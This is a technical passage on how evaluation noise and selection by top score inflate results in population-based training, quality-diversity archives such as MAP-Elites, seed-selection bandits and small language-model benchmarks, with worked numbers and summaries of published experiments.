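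The t-test protects against erratic policies because it accounts for the spread of the returns. In the earlier example, steady policies always return 10, while gamblers return 18 or 0 with equal chance and average 9. The table gives the chance of each replacement when a steady policy and a gambler are compared after ten episodes each, with the t-test at the usual 5% level.

| Rule | Gambler overwrites steady policy | Steady policy overwrites gambler |
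|---|---|---|
| Higher average wins | 38% | 62% |
| Higher average and t-test | 1.1% | 5.5% |

With the t-test, most comparisons lead to no replacement, but when PBT does replace an agent, it is about five times as likely to copy the better agent over the worse one as the reverse. Without the test, it is less than twice as likely. However, with the test, a weak agent may train for a long time before PBT replaces it.

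PBT ends by returning the highest scorer, and no replacement rule protects this step from the winner's curse. In their reinforcement-learning results, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the best agent under PBT with the best of an equally large random search, whose agents train independently with randomly drawn hyperparameters. Both winners benefit from selection, but evaluation luck may inflate their scores by different amounts. Repeated copying makes the PBT agents similar, so differences between their scores are more likely to be noise. Suppose there are 40 agents, test noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true means have a standard deviation of 30 under random search and 5 under PBT. If the noise and true means are normally distributed, the winner's score is on average about 7 points too high under random search and 19 points too high under PBT. A fresh evaluation of both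 winners would remove this difference in bias.

The same paper's translation experiment also tested PBT on sentences that were not used for selection. On the sentences used for selection, PBT raised a heavily tuned system's score on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations, from 23.71 to 24.23. On the separate set, the score rose from 22.30 to 22.65, so most of the gain carried over.

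### Passing on a lucky start

PBT copies an agent's weights, so the copy keeps any advantage that came from lucky training but not one that came from lucky evaluation, and on average it will score no better than the agent's true mean. The next ten episodes also replace the original's lucky score. In this respect, PBT is safer than a search that archives old scores and never retests them.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that PBT spreads "exploration luck". When an agent happens to find a reward early, PBT soon copies it throughout the population, so every agent benefits from its discovery. On 15 levels of a three-dimensional navigation environment, the best of 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance under PBT and 93% under random search.

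To find out how much of this came from copying, they ran a version that copied weights but never changed hyperparameters. With 20 agents on four levels, it beat random search on two (56.0 against 42.6, and 34.6 against 27.9) and lost on the other two (56.3 against 77.4, and 74.2 against 82.2). The full method beat random search on all four.

In each of two experiments, the agents' family trees showed that the entire final population descended from a single initial agent. Forty agents at the end of PBT are therefore not forty independent results. Measuring how well PBT usually works requires repeating the whole procedure with new seeds, just as measuring "train ten and keep the best" requires several batches of ten.

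### Why the current leader can be the wrong one to copy

Copying the current leader can fail even when every score is accurate, because the agent that is best now may not be best later. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured how much this matters over long training. They trained 32 agents with PPO on five simulated bodies, scored each agent on 512 episodes, and replaced the worst quarter every million steps. They repeated each experiment with seven seeds. The table gives the interquartile mean of the best agent's score across the seeds.

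| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

Population-based training (PBT) led on three of the five tasks after 50 million steps but trailed on four of them after a billion. On Walker2D, it barely improved over the last 950 million steps.

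Evaluation noise can't explain why PBT trailed by more than 3,000 points. If a Walker2D policy's returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 points, an average over 512 episodes has a standard error of 44. The highest-scoring of 32 equally good agents would then look only about 90 points better than it is.

Doulazmi and colleagues blame short-sighted selection, which causes two problems. Lowering the learning rate usually brings a quick gain, because the policy settles into what it already does well, but later discoveries become less likely. PBT selects for the quick gain, so low learning rates spread through the population. Repeated copying also removes variety. For example, the Humanoid can earn a good reward by running on one leg, and once every agent runs that way, none is left to develop a better gait.

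A later experiment fixed all hyperparameters at their default values, so that PBT could only copy weights. Copying alone beat 32 independent runs on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, so part of PBT's advantage can come from exploiting lucky runs rather than from tuning. On some other tasks, copying did worse than the independent runs. Loss of variety in the population must have caused this, because the learning rates were fixed and could not fall.

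Longer tests would correct selection on noise but not this problem. Selecting less often helps. On Humanoid, PBT did best when it replaced agents every 50 million steps, the longest interval tried. Doulazmi and colleagues' own method divides the 32 agents into four groups with intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. When a slow group pulls ahead of a fast one, its agents replace some of the fast group's. Fast groups pass only their weights to slow groups, so the fast groups' low learning rates can't spread. After a billion steps, this method scored 23,793 on Humanoid and 9,545 on Walker2D, and it beat random search on all five tasks. Its scores come from the same 512 episodes used to pick the best agent, but tests of that length keep any winner's curse small.

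Two of PBT's inventors, Dalibard and Jaderberg, proposed an earlier remedy in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). Their method judges some agents by how fast they improve instead of by their current score. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To separate the value of a hyperparameter schedule from the luck of the network that followed it, they ran a test with fresh seeds. They traced the learning rates that had led to PBT's best network and trained a new network from scratch on the same schedule.

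PBT's best networks averaged 70.9% on the test photographs, and the new networks averaged 71.7%. If training luck had contributed much to the winners' accuracy, the replay should have scored lower. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new networks also trained on the photographs that PBT had set aside for selection, less than 1% of the total. In the same kind of replay, a hand-designed schedule reached 76.6% and the new method's schedule reached 76.5%, so PBT's fault here was that it reliably found a poor schedule. Jordan's experiments with image classifiers also give reason to expect little training luck. In reinforcement learning, where exploration matters, a replay could turn out quite differently.

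### Language models: a margin before replacing

Evaluation noise is a bigger problem when tests are short. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, 2026) applied PBT to language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as logic puzzles. Testing a language model is slow, so they kept the validation sets small. The set for Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, had 229 questions, and the model answered each one twice. At an accuracy near 78%, the standard deviation of a model's score over repeated tests on the same questions could be as high as about two percentage points.

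To avoid reacting to such noise, this version of PBT changes a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by a set margin. If the gap is more than 5% of the best score and more than the standard deviation of the population's scores, PBT overwrites the model's weights. When the best score is 80%, for example, a model has to be more than four points behind before PBT replaces it. If the gap is smaller than that but more than about 2%, the model keeps its weights and only its hyperparameters change. *Sample Factory* (2020) describes a much wider margin for agents that play a shooting game, where PBT copies the best agent only over those with less than half its win rate.

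How well a four-point threshold works depends on the true noise in the scores. If all eight models are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the lowest scorer trails the highest by more than four points about 9% of the time. With a standard deviation of two points, this happens 85% of the time. Replacing one model with an equally good one does no immediate harm, but it reduces variety. Xu and colleagues also let a weak model copy old saved versions that scored at least as high as the current best, so a lucky score can remain in use long after it was measured.

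The most informative comparison for studying training luck started from hyperparameters that the researchers had already tuned by hand. They trained eight independent copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with different seeds, and eight more under PBT with the same computing budget. The table gives accuracy on 998 separate test questions, averaged over the last fifth of training.

| Enigmata, tuned start | Average of the eight | Highest on validation | Lowest on validation |
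|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| PBT, copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Full PBT | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |

The independent run with the highest validation score beat the average by 2.6 points on questions that were not used to choose it. If the validation scores had reflected only luck, the chosen run should have scored about 75.4%. Each test score is an average of roughly six evaluations, so randomness in the answers adds an error of about half a point at most. The lead is therefore probably a lasting difference that arose by chance during training. PBT's lead of 0.1 points over the chosen run is well within the noise.

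Copying raised the average to about the level of the best independent run, but no higher. For a developer who will deploy one model and already has good hyperparameters, keeping the best of eight independent runs would have worked as well as PBT in this case.

However, this result comes from one group of eight runs on one benchmark, and it doesn't generalise well. On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, programming and other tasks, the independent run chosen by validation scored 56.8%, against 62.0% for the model chosen from the PBT population. On AppWorld, where models operate simulated phone apps, the chosen PBT model scored higher than the chosen independent run on the normal test set (86.9% against 78.5%) but lower on the harder one (64.2% against 68.4%).

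The AppWorld results also show that selecting by validation score can pick a weaker model when there are only 55 validation tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a third group from varied hyperparameters with no copying, and the run with the best validation score got 72.8% on the normal test set, below its group's average of 75.6%. Within the PBT population, the model with the lowest validation score did better on the harder test set than the one with the highest. The researchers repeated the full PBT experiment only on Nemotron, where the second population averaged 59.8%, close to the first's 60.6%.

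With badly chosen hyperparameters, copying made a much larger difference. On Enigmata, independent runs improved at first and then collapsed, averaging 40.9% at the end, and the one chosen by validation scored only 45.9%. Copying alone raised the average to 70.1%, and full PBT raised it to 76.4%. Part of this advantage comes from going back to earlier weights. A developer with independent runs could do the same by keeping the best checkpoint from before the collapse, but the table's averages don't reflect this because they cover only the last fifth of training.

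Xu and colleagues also ran a fresh-seed check, training eight new models with one fixed setting that combined the final hyperparameters of the Nemotron population. These models beat the original independent runs but not PBT, so the final settings explain only part of the gain. The rest could come from changing the settings during training or from inheriting good weights. A version of PBT that changed hyperparameters but never copied weights averaged 52.2%, compared with 49.3% for independent runs and 60.6% for full PBT, which suggests that inherited weights matter a lot.

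The winner's curse may have inflated the difference in one of the paper's comparisons. A population of 16 models reached a best test score of 81.0%, compared with 79.4% for a population of 8. Each figure is the highest single evaluation of any model at any time during training, so the larger population had about twice as many chances at a lucky score. Even for the population of 8, this maximum is 1.3 percentage points above the 78.1% average of the model selected by validation.

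### Choosing among seeds as a bandit problem

A developer can also benefit from a lucky run without copying it, by keeping all the runs separate and giving the promising ones more training. This resembles the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others. Here each seed is a machine, and playing it means running one episode and training on the result.

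Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, analyse this approach, including the case where the agents differ only in their seeds. If each run fails independently with probability γ, all M runs fail with probability γᴹ. To keep this below δ, the developer needs

M = log δ / log γ

runs, rounded up. If 30% of runs fail, four runs are enough to reduce the chance of total failure below 1%.

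The developer must still work out which run has succeeded without training all of them to the end. Afshar and Pacchiano use a selection method called D³RB, which estimates a value d for each agent, defined as the total reward the agent loses compared with an ideal policy, divided by the square root of the number of episodes it has played. Each round, D³RB plays the agent whose estimated d, multiplied by the square root of its number of episodes, is smallest. If an agent's average reward is clearly below the best agent's, even after allowing for noise and for the learning still to be expected, D³RB doubles its estimate for that agent and gives it fewer episodes from then on. Each agent's training time ends up roughly proportional to 1/d², so if two agents have d values of 1 and 2, the better one gets about 80% of the episodes.

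Ordinary bandit methods assume that a machine's payout never changes, but agents improve with training. Afshar and Pacchiano tested several methods for choosing among five PPO agents with different learning rates. UCB, a standard method, was ahead early in training, but it committed to an agent that learned quickly at first and then levelled off. PBT is short-sighted in the same way. D³RB did better in the long run because it kept giving the other agents some episodes.

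The paper proves a theorem about agents that differ only in their seeds but reports no experiment on them. The theorem bounds the total reward lost during training, which is not quite what matters to a developer who will deploy one policy and discard the rest. The bound grows with the number of agents, because every extra seed takes episodes away from the others.

In another version of the problem, the *max K-armed bandit*, the goal is the highest single result instead of the highest total. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) applies it to the choice of learning algorithms and their hyperparameters. This goal suits a developer who keeps only the best policy. Like any selection by top score, it favours options with a wide spread of results, which helps only if the spread comes from randomness in training.

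### Does PBT favour erratic policies?

Selecting once by the highest score favours erratic policies. PBT selects repeatedly, which could make the problem worse, depending partly on how it decides which agents to remove.

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical model of PBT in which the chance of copying an agent is proportional to e^F, where F is its score. If training between copies is long enough, the population evolves as if each hyperparameter setting had the score

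log E[e^F]

where E is the average over the networks that the setting produces. This is never lower than the average of F, and it is higher when the scores vary. Suppose one setting always produces a score of 2, while another produces 0 or 4 with equal chance. The formula gives 2 for the first and about 3.3 for the second, so the variable setting spreads although its average is no better. For normally distributed scores, the bonus is half the variance.

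The spread in this model is between trained networks, so it is a form of training luck. The same arithmetic would apply to erratic policies if F came from a few noisy episodes. A wide spread gets a bonus because the model removes agents at random. Borghi and colleagues also describe a version that removes an agent with a chance proportional to e^(−F). In that version, a wide spread raises the chance of removal as well as the chance of copying, because it makes both very low and very high scores more common. The two effects cancel if the averages are equal and the spread is symmetric.

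Truncation selection works in a similar way. With ten steady policies and ten gamblers, each tested for ten episodes, PBT removes four agents, almost all of them gamblers, and makes four copies, of which about 3.3 are gamblers on average. The number of steady policies therefore rises by about two thirds of a policy per round, although most of the top-ranked agents are gamblers. The final choice is still a weak point because PBT returns the agent with the highest score. Even if only three of the twenty agents are gamblers, that agent is a gambler 76% of the time.

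These calculations leave out the training between rounds, so they don't show what happens in practice. None of the PBT studies described above measures whether a policy's returns vary more from episode to episode under PBT, though other work may have done so. Some measure the spread between runs or between models instead. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) compares how much results vary over five repetitions of PBT and of random search. Xu and colleagues report that on Nemotron, with a larger model, the standard deviation between the eight models' test scores was 0.6 points under PBT and 3.4 points for independent runs. Copying should reduce the spread between models, but that spread doesn't show how consistent any one model is.

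The measurement would need little extra computing. Doulazmi and colleagues already test every agent on 512 episodes and average the returns. They could use the individual returns to compare the standard deviation and the worst tenth of episodes for the agents that PBT and random search select. They would have to compare agents with similar averages, because policies that score higher often have more room to vary.

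## Evolutionary search with noisy scores: archives that keep lucky solutions

PBT rescores its agents every round, so a lucky score soon disappears. Some evolutionary methods instead store each policy's score and never check it again. The most widely used of these is MAP-Elites, a form of *quality-diversity* search, which produces a collection of good policies that behave differently from one another. For example, a walking robot with a damaged leg can switch to a gait that doesn't need that leg.

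### How a lucky score keeps its place

MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells. For a two-legged walker, the two axes might be the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Each cell holds at most one policy, its *elite*, and the elites together form the *archive*. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick some elites at random as parents.
2. Copy them and change the copies' weights at random.
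3. Test each new policy once, recording its score and its behaviour.
4. Put the new policy in the cell that matches its behaviour if the cell is empty or its elite has a lower recorded score.

If scores are exact, step 4 can only improve the archive, but with noisy scores it can keep a worse policy. Suppose the policies that reach a cell are the steady ones and gamblers from the earlier example. A gambler that returns 18 in its only test takes the cell. A steady policy that returns 10 every time can never displace it, even though the gambler's true mean is 9.

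Ordinary noise has a similar effect. Suppose every policy that reaches a cell has the same true mean, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. After 1,000 arrivals, the elite's recorded score is on average 32 points too high. A newcomer whose true mean is 10 points higher then has less than a 2% chance of replacing the elite. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extract-QD Framework* that only an even luckier policy can replace a lucky one, so the recorded scores drift further from the true values.

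*Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk in only 1% of tests. If the search produces 100 such controllers and tests each one once, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes the robot walk and enters the archive as a walking controller.

Errors in measuring behaviour can also put a solution in the wrong cell. If a faulty sensor records a four-legged gait as three-legged, that gait may enter a cell meant for three-legged gaits and beat all the real ones.

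### What retesting reveals

In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added the same random noise to every policy's score and behaviour on three tasks, then retested the finished archives 50 times. Fewer than 20% of the elites found by MAP-Elites were in the right cell. The grids had about 10,000 cells, so even a small error could put a policy in the wrong one.

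Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, used four simulated tasks. For a robot arm and a six-legged robot, they again added the same noise to every policy's results. For a two-legged walker and the four-legged Ant, they randomly varied the starting position, which affects some policies more than others. For instance, a hopping gait is more likely to end in a fall if the wrong leg starts too high.

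Flageat and Cully retested each elite 512 times, took its median score and behaviour, and moved it to the cell for that behaviour. If two elites belonged in the same cell, they kept only the better one. The loss is the fraction of the archive's total score that disappears in this correction. MAP-Elites had the largest loss of all the methods except on Ant, where random search lost about as much. On the walker, the corrected archive from random search was better than the one from MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing close relatives of its elites until one of them gets a lucky score.

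They also measured *reproducibility*, meaning how consistently a policy's behaviour falls in the same place on the grid. For each elite, they divided the variance of its behaviour by the largest variance seen in that cell and subtracted the result from one, then added up these values over the archive. On this measure, MAP-Elites did worse on the walker and Ant than methods that retest their elites. Earlier work had found that MAP-Elites favours policies with variable behaviour because they can land in many cells. Random search, which selects less strongly, produced more reproducible policies than MAP-Elites on the walker but less reproducible ones on Ant.

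This measure is closer to what the PBT studies lack, but it covers only behaviour on the grid, and a policy can land in the same cell every time while its returns vary widely. The measure is also a sum, so an archive with a few very consistent policies can score the same as one with many moderately consistent ones.

### Five ways to treat the elites

The methods that Flageat and Cully discuss differ in how a policy gets into a cell and how it can lose its place.

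| Method | Rule |
|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | One test per newcomer; the higher recorded score wins |
| Repeated sampling | Several tests per newcomer; the higher average wins |
| Adaptive sampling | A newcomer must still be ahead after as many tests as the elite has had; each failed challenge triggers a retest of the elite |
| Archive-sampling | One retest of every stored policy in each generation |
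| Deep-Grid | Many policies per cell; every newcomer enters and, if the cell is full, replaces a random one |

Repeated sampling makes lucky scores rarer but doesn't remove a lucky elite once it is in the archive. With ten tests each, there is still a 91% chance that at least one of five gamblers beats every steady policy. It also uses up tests on poor candidates and rejects policies that can walk only some of the time but might have led to better ones. With the same number of tests, repeated sampling did no better than plain MAP-Elites on Ant and the six-legged robot.

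Adaptive sampling catches lucky elites. However, in the 2020 experiments, a version that never moved elites between cells did worse than plain MAP-Elites. When a good policy was in the wrong cell, retesting confirmed its high score, and the policies that belonged there could not displace it. A version that moved elites needed fewer tests to do about as well as testing every newcomer 50 times. Its main drawback is that it runs slowly, because the number of tests one policy needs depends on the results of others, so computers can't run all the tests in parallel.

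Archive-sampling is easier to run in parallel. Suppose a high-variance policy entered a cell with a score of 18, and the cell also keeps a steady policy in reserve. Half the time, the high-variance policy scores 0 on its first retest, which lowers its average to 9, and the steady policy replaces it as the cell's elite. But a new policy with one lucky test can still displace an elite that has been tested a hundred times, so the final archive needs a fresh evaluation too. Flageat and Cully tried testing each new policy as many times as the median elite, which produced slightly better archives but took longer.

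Deep-Grid relies on consistent policies, whose offspring tend to land in the same cell and gradually fill it, while a lucky policy eventually loses its place. In the 2020 experiments, Deep-Grid put only about 20% of its cells in the wrong place. In 2023, it was the best method on three of the four tasks, but Archive-sampling and its variant beat it on Ant, the hardest task, when given enough tests.

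Deep-Grid works less well when very different networks can behave alike, because one policy in a cell is then a poor guide to the others. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) reports experiments on simulated robots controlled by networks with about 20,000 weights. Deep-Grid's loss on retesting was close to that of MAP-Elites, whereas testing each new policy ten times reduced the loss on all four tasks.

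The 2025 method, Extract-ME, uses a quarter of its tests to retest elites. With 128 tests per generation, for example, it would test 96 new policies and retest 32 stored ones, choosing the most promising in each cell more often. It removes the chosen policies from the archive, adds the new results to their records, and makes them compete for a place again. Flageat, Huber and colleagues found that it matched or beat the best earlier method on every task they tried. They also added it to PGA-MAP-Elites, which combines MAP-Elites with reinforcement learning. This improved the archives on all three walking tasks without increasing the total number of tests, so retesting stored policies helped more than testing the same number of new ones.

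Even with better measurement, users have to decide how much performance to give up for reproducibility, since faster gaits may also fall more often. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues developed methods that let users set this trade-off. These generally produced better archives than earlier methods, even by the usual total score, perhaps because they kept policies that led to better ones later.

### Repairing a finished archive

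*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) proposes repairing an archive after the search. Its method, ARIA, retests each policy to find the cell where it belongs on average. It then tries thousands of small random changes to the policy's weights. It ranks versions that land in the cell above those that miss it, and ranks those that land by score. ARIA moves the weights towards the best versions and repeats this up to 100 times. To fill an empty cell, it starts from a policy in a neighbouring one.

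According to the abstract, ARIA improves both quality and coverage by at least 50% for any given archive. The reported experiments support this figure for coverage (the share of cells still filled after retesting) on all three tasks. The table compares total scores after retesting. The methods in its first two rows were allowed as many tests as ARIA.

| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
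| MAP-Elites | 506 | 118 | 67 |
| Repeated sampling, 32 tests per policy | 534 | 307 | 169 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 722 | 766 | 81 |
| ARIA, starting from one well-trained policy | 587 | 581 | 248 |

On the walker, using ARIA to repair a MAP-Elites archive gave a worse total than repeated sampling from the start. ARIA did better there when it started from a single policy trained for a high average score. The repair did make behaviour much more consistent. On Ant, the chance that a fresh test landed in the right cell was 44% with ARIA and 1.3% with MAP-Elites, averaged over all 1,024 cells with empty ones counted as zero.

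ARIA used about 400,000 tests per cell on the arm and Ant tasks, or about 400 million in all, compared with 2 million for the search that produced the original archive.

### Retesting only the top ten

Genetic algorithms also copy and randomly change high-scoring policies, but without a grid of behaviours. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues used one to train networks with over four million weights on 13 Atari games. In each generation, about 1,000 policies played one episode each, and the top 20 became parents. The algorithm also carried one policy over unchanged, chosen by testing ten leading candidates, including the policy carried over previously, on 30 more episodes each. At the end of each run, they took the policy with the highest score from any generation and tested it on 200 fresh episodes.

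The fresh episodes remove evaluation luck from the published score, but the parents are still selected on a single episode. If 500 of the 1,000 policies were gamblers and 500 were steady, about 250 gamblers would return 18. They would fill all 20 parent places and all ten places in the first generation's retest, so the retest would compare only gamblers.

At least one of the Atari policies still scored well when retested. It was found by random search, scored 3,620 in the game Frostbite, and had a median score of 3,170 over 200 fresh tests, a drop of 12%.

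In an earlier experiment with a walking humanoid, Such and colleagues averaged five episodes per policy and did not retest the top policies before choosing which one to carry over. They thought retesting probably would not have changed the overall result, but they lacked the computing power to check.

### Does repeated selection breed risk-taking?

When winners pass on their weights, a small advantage for erratic policies could grow with every round. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) analyses a similar question about animals and people. In some species, a few leading males father most of the offspring, and one might expect this to favour risk-takers.

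In their main model, each individual inherits a lottery, a set of outcomes with fixed probabilities. In each generation, the members of an infinitely large population form random groups of m, and everyone plays their lottery once. The individual with the highest outcome in each group has m offspring with the same lottery, and the others have none.

Dekel and Scotchmer prove that a lottery takes over the population if its holders win more than their proportional share of contests in every mixed group. In small groups, this condition doesn't always favour the riskier lottery. Suppose a safe lottery always pays 1, and a risky one pays 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. In groups of two, the safe lottery wins two thirds of the mixed contests and takes over. If the risky lottery instead pays 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, it still averages 1 but wins two thirds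 of the mixed contests and takes over.

In large groups, the winner usually has an exceptionally high outcome. One lottery *tail-dominates* another if, for every outcome above some level, it is at least as likely to exceed that outcome, and for some of them more likely. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that a lottery that tail-dominates all the others takes over if the groups are large enough. For the lottery that pays 2.5, groups of five are enough.

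This result doesn't depend on average scores, so a high-variance policy can take over even if it is worse on average. With one test episode per policy, high-variance policies take over from steady ones in groups of three or more. In groups of ten, their share grows from 1% to 5%, 22%, 69% and 99% over four generations.

The results are weaker if the whole population competes at once and a single winner produces the next generation, apart from rare mutations. Suppose one lottery pays 1 or 2 and another pays 0 or 2, each with equal chance. The first is better, but in a large population the winner almost always has a 2, so the lower outcomes have little effect and neither lottery takes over permanently. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that a lottery will prevail in a large population, with suitably rare mutations, if it can pay more than the other's maximum. High-variance policies meet this condition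 when they compete with steady ones.

Developers can make the test longer, which the model doesn't allow for. With ten episodes per test, a small number of gamblers will spread if the groups have at least three members. The groups need at least eight members with 100 episodes, and several thousand with 1,000. MAP-Elites without retesting is like a contest in a group that keeps growing, because an elite's recorded score has to beat the score of every policy that later lands in its cell.

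Best-of-n selection happens only once, so the advantage of erratic policies can't build up over generations. The developer can also retest the winner and reject it if it scores poorly. In the model, a retest would come too late because a lucky winner has already had its offspring.

Dekel and Scotchmer interpret their result as the evolution of a preference for risk, but they assume that individuals face the same choices often enough for selection to act on each choice. Selection in one maze can favour a policy that takes the icy ledge, but this doesn't show that the policy would take risks in a different maze.

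## Language models: small benchmarks, repeated runs and private variants

A language model that solves problems is also a policy. An episode is one attempt at one question, and the return is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most models choose each word partly at random, so the same model can solve a question in one attempt and fail it in the next. Its test score therefore changes from run to run, even without retraining.

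In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by running nine reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. Two of the tests are very small. AMC'23 has 40 questions, and AIME'24, from an American school competition, has 30, so one more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

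The reported standard deviations between runs are 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since the average of 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In the paper's main results, with ten runs per model, no standard deviation on AIME'24 exceeds 9 points. Even 5 points is enough to create a convincing false improvement. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten runs of this same model would score about 7.4 points above its average.

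### Retesting the reported gains

Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve R1-Distill-1.5B, and Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models under uniform conditions. The table gives averages over ten runs for some of these models, with the standard deviation between single runs in brackets.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) |
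| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 22.7 (5.6) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 24.0 (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant gains. They note that the improvements on AIME'24 fall within the spread of the starting model's own scores. That comparison is too strict, because the spread describes single runs and each model's result is an average of ten. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to explain by random variation in the answers. But its lead on AIME'25 was only 1.7 points, well within the noise.

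Chance variation in the models' answers can't explain every missing gain either. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, and according to the paper they had averaged 32 answers per question, which brings the standard error below one point. Differences in test conditions are a more likely cause. One Open-RS model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, shifted some models' scores by up to 15 points.

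Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not already been trained on examples of worked reasoning. A method called Oat-Zero raised a small model's score on MATH500, a 500-question test, from 51.7% to 73.5%.

### Luck in the answers and luck in the questions

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces luck in the answers, but all ten runs use the same questions, and another 30 questions of the same kind could suit the model better or worse. The published figures are enough to estimate this second kind of evaluation luck. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving question i, and p its average over the questions. Then

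p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, the left-hand side is 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. The first term on the right is 30 times the variance between runs, or 30 × 0.048² = 0.069. That leaves 0.136 for the variance of the pᵢ, a standard deviation of 37 points, so the model solves some questions nearly every time and others almost never. Drawing a new set of 30 questions would move its true average by about 37/√30 = 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the variation from sampling answers from 4.8 points to 1.5, but doesn't reduce the 6.7 points from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, part of the variation from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between their scores, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

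These small tests are still in use, although newer models have long overtaken the ones in that study. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) tests a training method on AIME'24, AIME'25 and a third competition, using a procedure that deals with both kinds of luck. Each model answers every question 16 times. The margin of error comes from a bootstrap that resamples the questions and compares each trained model with its starting point on the same questions. The researchers trained each of five models with three seeds. All 15 trained models scored below their starting points, and the margin of error on the difference excluded zero for four of the five original models.

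Scores on larger tests vary less between runs, but they are still noisy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for coding agents, in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of six configurations ten times at two temperatures. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, by the formula for power given earlier.

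On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports five scores for one unchanged model: 27.8, 32.2, 32.4, 33.5 and 34.4. Over 27 repeated runs of nine configurations, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Reporting the best of five runs would raise the score by about 2.3 points on average.

### Training the same model again

These repeated tests all use a finished model, so they measure luck in evaluation but not in training. DeepScaleR's 8-point lead is good evidence that this particular model is better, but weaker evidence that its training method is.

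Several recent studies repeated the training but did only three runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three seeds for models that learned programming by reinforcement learning, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) does the same for a small model trained by AI agents. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared three nearly identical runs of a coding agent, which differed in how long training lasted before the model was saved and, in one case, in the learning rate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught a model to reason in Greek by training it to imitate worked examples, without reinforcement learning.

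| Study | Trained model | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming, 32 billion parameters | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* | Five reasoning models | At most 0.9 |
| Raoof and colleagues | Coding agent, average of several tests | 0.8 to 1.0 |
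| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Five subjects, scored separately | Mostly 1 to 3, up to 6.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Reasoning in Greek | 4.4 |

Some of this spread is evaluation luck. If the three competitions in the self-distillation study have 30 questions each, luck in the answers alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so training luck would explain little of the spread. Raoof and colleagues separated evaluation luck from training luck by testing one of their models twice. The two results differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most tests, and by about 11 points on a test with only 50 tasks. They concluded that most of the variation on any single test came from evaluation. When scores were averaged over several tests, the three runs differed by at most 1.6 points on the core tests and 2 points on the others.

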